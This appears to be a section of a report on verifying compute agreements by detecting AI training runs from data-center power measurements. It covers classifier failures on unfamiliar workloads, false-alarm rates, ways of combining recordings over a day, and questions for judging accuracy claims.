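A change of software alone can cause such a failure. Kimpson trained a copy of Gargiulo and Kulp's single-chip classifier on 300 new recordings, and it reached an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out groups of recordings. When Kimpson applied it to recordings made with the same chip and probe during prefill for a different small language model, it labeled every window of this ordinary inference as training. Of two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, one labeled 2.4% of the same windows as training, and the other, which had also learned from examples of disguised training,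 labeled all of them as training. A classifier that scored 97% on unfamiliar AI models in its original test can therefore still misclassify a common workload.

The path from the chips to the meter can also change. Cheerla notes that a facility can switch its backup power system to a mode that lets grid power bypass it, and a threshold set in one mode might not suit the other. Grid rules give operators another reason to change the path. The utility Southern Company limits a facility's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. One estimate puts the swing from 100,000 H100s training together at 66.7 megawatts, so a site running them would have to smooth out most of it.

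Smoothing the power draw would not necessarily hide a training run. The detector compares the fluctuation at each frequency with the typical fluctuation at the same moment, so equipment that reduced all frequencies equally should have little effect on detection until the meter's own noise became significant. Equipment that mainly reduced fluctuations at the training rhythm would make detection harder.

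Experience with facility models is another reason to be cautious about simulated results. Cheerla found two comparisons between a standard data center model and measured events, and the model failed to match the measurements in both. Adjusting the model to each event reduced the error, but nobody tested the adjusted model on another event. These models describe how a site reacts to grid faults, not what its chips are computing, but modeling either one depends on equipment whose settings owners often keep private.

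An operator might also disguise training on purpose, although in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations this seldom hid a run for a whole day.

Methods that rely less on examples may be less affected by unfamiliar sites, as Hart's method was in Klemenjak and colleagues' refrigerator test. The facility detector needs only a threshold, not labeled examples of AI training, so an unfamiliar site is more likely to change its false-alarm rate than to impair its ability to find a rhythm in power use.

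### How many alarms would be false

The detector's 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute recording. A day contains 288 of them, so a site with no dominant training run would cause about 2.9 false alarms a day, or 86 in a 30-day month.

How much an alarm means also depends on how many sites are training. If p is the share of sites that are training, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate, then:

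Share of alarms that are correct = p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·a]

If one site in 100 is training, and the detector catches 96% of training and wrongly flags 1% of other sites, one recording at each of 100 sites produces an average of 0.96 true alarms and 0.99 false ones. An alarm is therefore about as likely to be wrong as right. The table applies the same rates to 1,000 sites.

| Sites that are training | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
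|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96 | 9 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.96 | 10 | 9% |

When training is rare, a higher detection rate barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. If one site in 100 is training and the false-alarm rate is 1%, raising the detection rate from 96% to 100% increases that share from 49% to 50%. Keeping the detection rate at 96% and cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would increase it to 66%.

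The same arithmetic partly explains the poor household scores for microwaves. The median REFIT microwave is on just 0.27% of the time. If a program detected 96% of the readings when such a microwave was on and gave false alarms on 1% of the others, only about one in five of its "on" reports would be right.

Nobody knows what share of monitored sites would break a future agreement. A verifier can make alarms more reliable by measuring power at sites already under suspicion for other reasons. If a whistleblower's report raises the chance of training at a site from 1% to 10%, an alarm there is 91% likely to be correct.

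### Combining recordings over a day

A verifier who flagged every site with at least one alarm in a day would flag about 94% of the honest ones. Requiring at least ten alarms works much better. If errors are independent between recordings, an honest site reaches ten on only about one day in 1,300, while a site that trains all day has about 276. With one training site among 100, the ten-alarm rule would correctly flag one site a day and wrongly flag an average of 0.07, so about 93% of its flags would be correct.

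Kimpson and colleagues tested a method that also takes account of how high each recording scores:

1. For each five-minute recording, they calculate p, which is roughly the share of 5,000 simulated recordings without a dominant training run that score at least as high.
2. They convert p into a factor, 1/(2√p). The factor is greater than 1 if p is below 0.25 and less than 1 if p is above it.
3. They multiply the factors together as the recordings arrive, and flag the site if the product exceeds 1,000.

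A recording that scores higher than all 5,000 has a factor of about 35, so two in a row would flag a site within ten minutes. At an honest site, the product typically shrinks by about 18% with each recording. In 2,000 simulated days without a dominant run, the method raised three false alarms, consistent with its intended limit of one in 1,000. The limit holds however often the verifier checks the result, whereas a counting rule needs a fixed observation period.

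The method becomes slow to flag runs in long-term monitoring. After a month of honest operation, the product would be so small that flagging a run would take more than a day and a half, even if every recording had a factor of 35. The verifier could restart the calculation every day, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. With a chance of one in 1,000 per restart, monitoring 100 honest sites would produce about three false alarms a month.

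### When errors persist

These calculations assume that a false alarm in one recording does not make another more likely in the next, but real errors often have a lasting cause. Suppose the 1% average comes entirely from one honest site in 100, where the cooling plant has a steady rhythm that triggers an alarm in every recording. Watching for a day or a month doesn't help, because that site will always look like a training site. If one of the other 99 is training, the verifier ends up with one true finding and one false one, about the same as after a single recording.

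False alarms are easier to handle when they come in shorter episodes. If they come in one-hour episodes but still average 1% of recordings, each episode produces 12 alarms in a row, and the ten-alarm rule would flag an honest site on about one day in five. Requiring alarms in half of the day's recordings would remove nearly all of these false flags and still catch a training run that lasted all day. A verifier therefore needs to know how long episodes of false alarms last before choosing how many alarms to require.

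The multiplication method is also sensitive to weaker errors. If every recording from an honest site scored higher than 80% of the simulated ones, none would exceed the 1% threshold. But each would have a factor of about 1.12, and the product would pass 1,000 in a little over five hours.

Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms at a real site could share a cause, such as a background load that persists for weeks. Calibrating the method on the site's own recordings would account for a cooling plant that ran throughout the calibration, but not for a batch of regular inference jobs that began the following month.

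An inspector may need to explain a persistent error only once, whereas random errors would keep sending inspectors back to look for causes that do not exist. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but is not a finding of a violation.

### Checking an accuracy claim

Five questions help to judge a claim that someone can identify AI training from power use.

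1. Did the researchers measure real work on many chips, at the point where the verifier's meter would be? Cheerla separates evidence from job records, racks, the main switchboard and the grid connection, because results from one do not establish what happens at another. Among the detection studies, Rahman and Tajdari's came closest, with servers of up to eight chips, but it used the chips' own counters.

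2. Did they test the method at facilities that supplied no data? They should have fixed every setting before seeing the test site, including the alarm threshold. Adjusting the threshold there is calibration, and the verifier would need to be able to do the same. Results for each site are more useful than an average, since household scores varied widely between groups of new houses.

3. Did the test include unfamiliar workloads? These should include new chips, new kinds of AI model, and ordinary work that was missing from the training data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, accuracy averaged 97.6% when the researchers left out one undisguised workload at a time. An average like that can conceal a complete failure on one workload, as happened with prefill in Kimpson's test.

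4. How many false alarms would there be per site per month? A percentage means little without the length of the recording. If the 3.06% false-alarm rate in Rahman and Tajdari's study applies to each 30-second window, it amounts to about 88 false alarms a day for every chip, while 1% per five-minute recording is 2.9 a day for a site. The test also has to last long enough. If a monitor raises no false alarms in T months, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/T a month, at 95% confidence. Showing that a site would have less than one a month therefore takes at least three months of monitoring without any.

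5. Which legitimate look-alikes did the researchers include? The list should cover bulk inference jobs, servers that run only prefill, scientific programs with synchronized steps, and the rhythms of cooling and power equipment. A classifier that separates training from inference perfectly can still mistake a simple power controller for training, as Kimpson and colleagues found.
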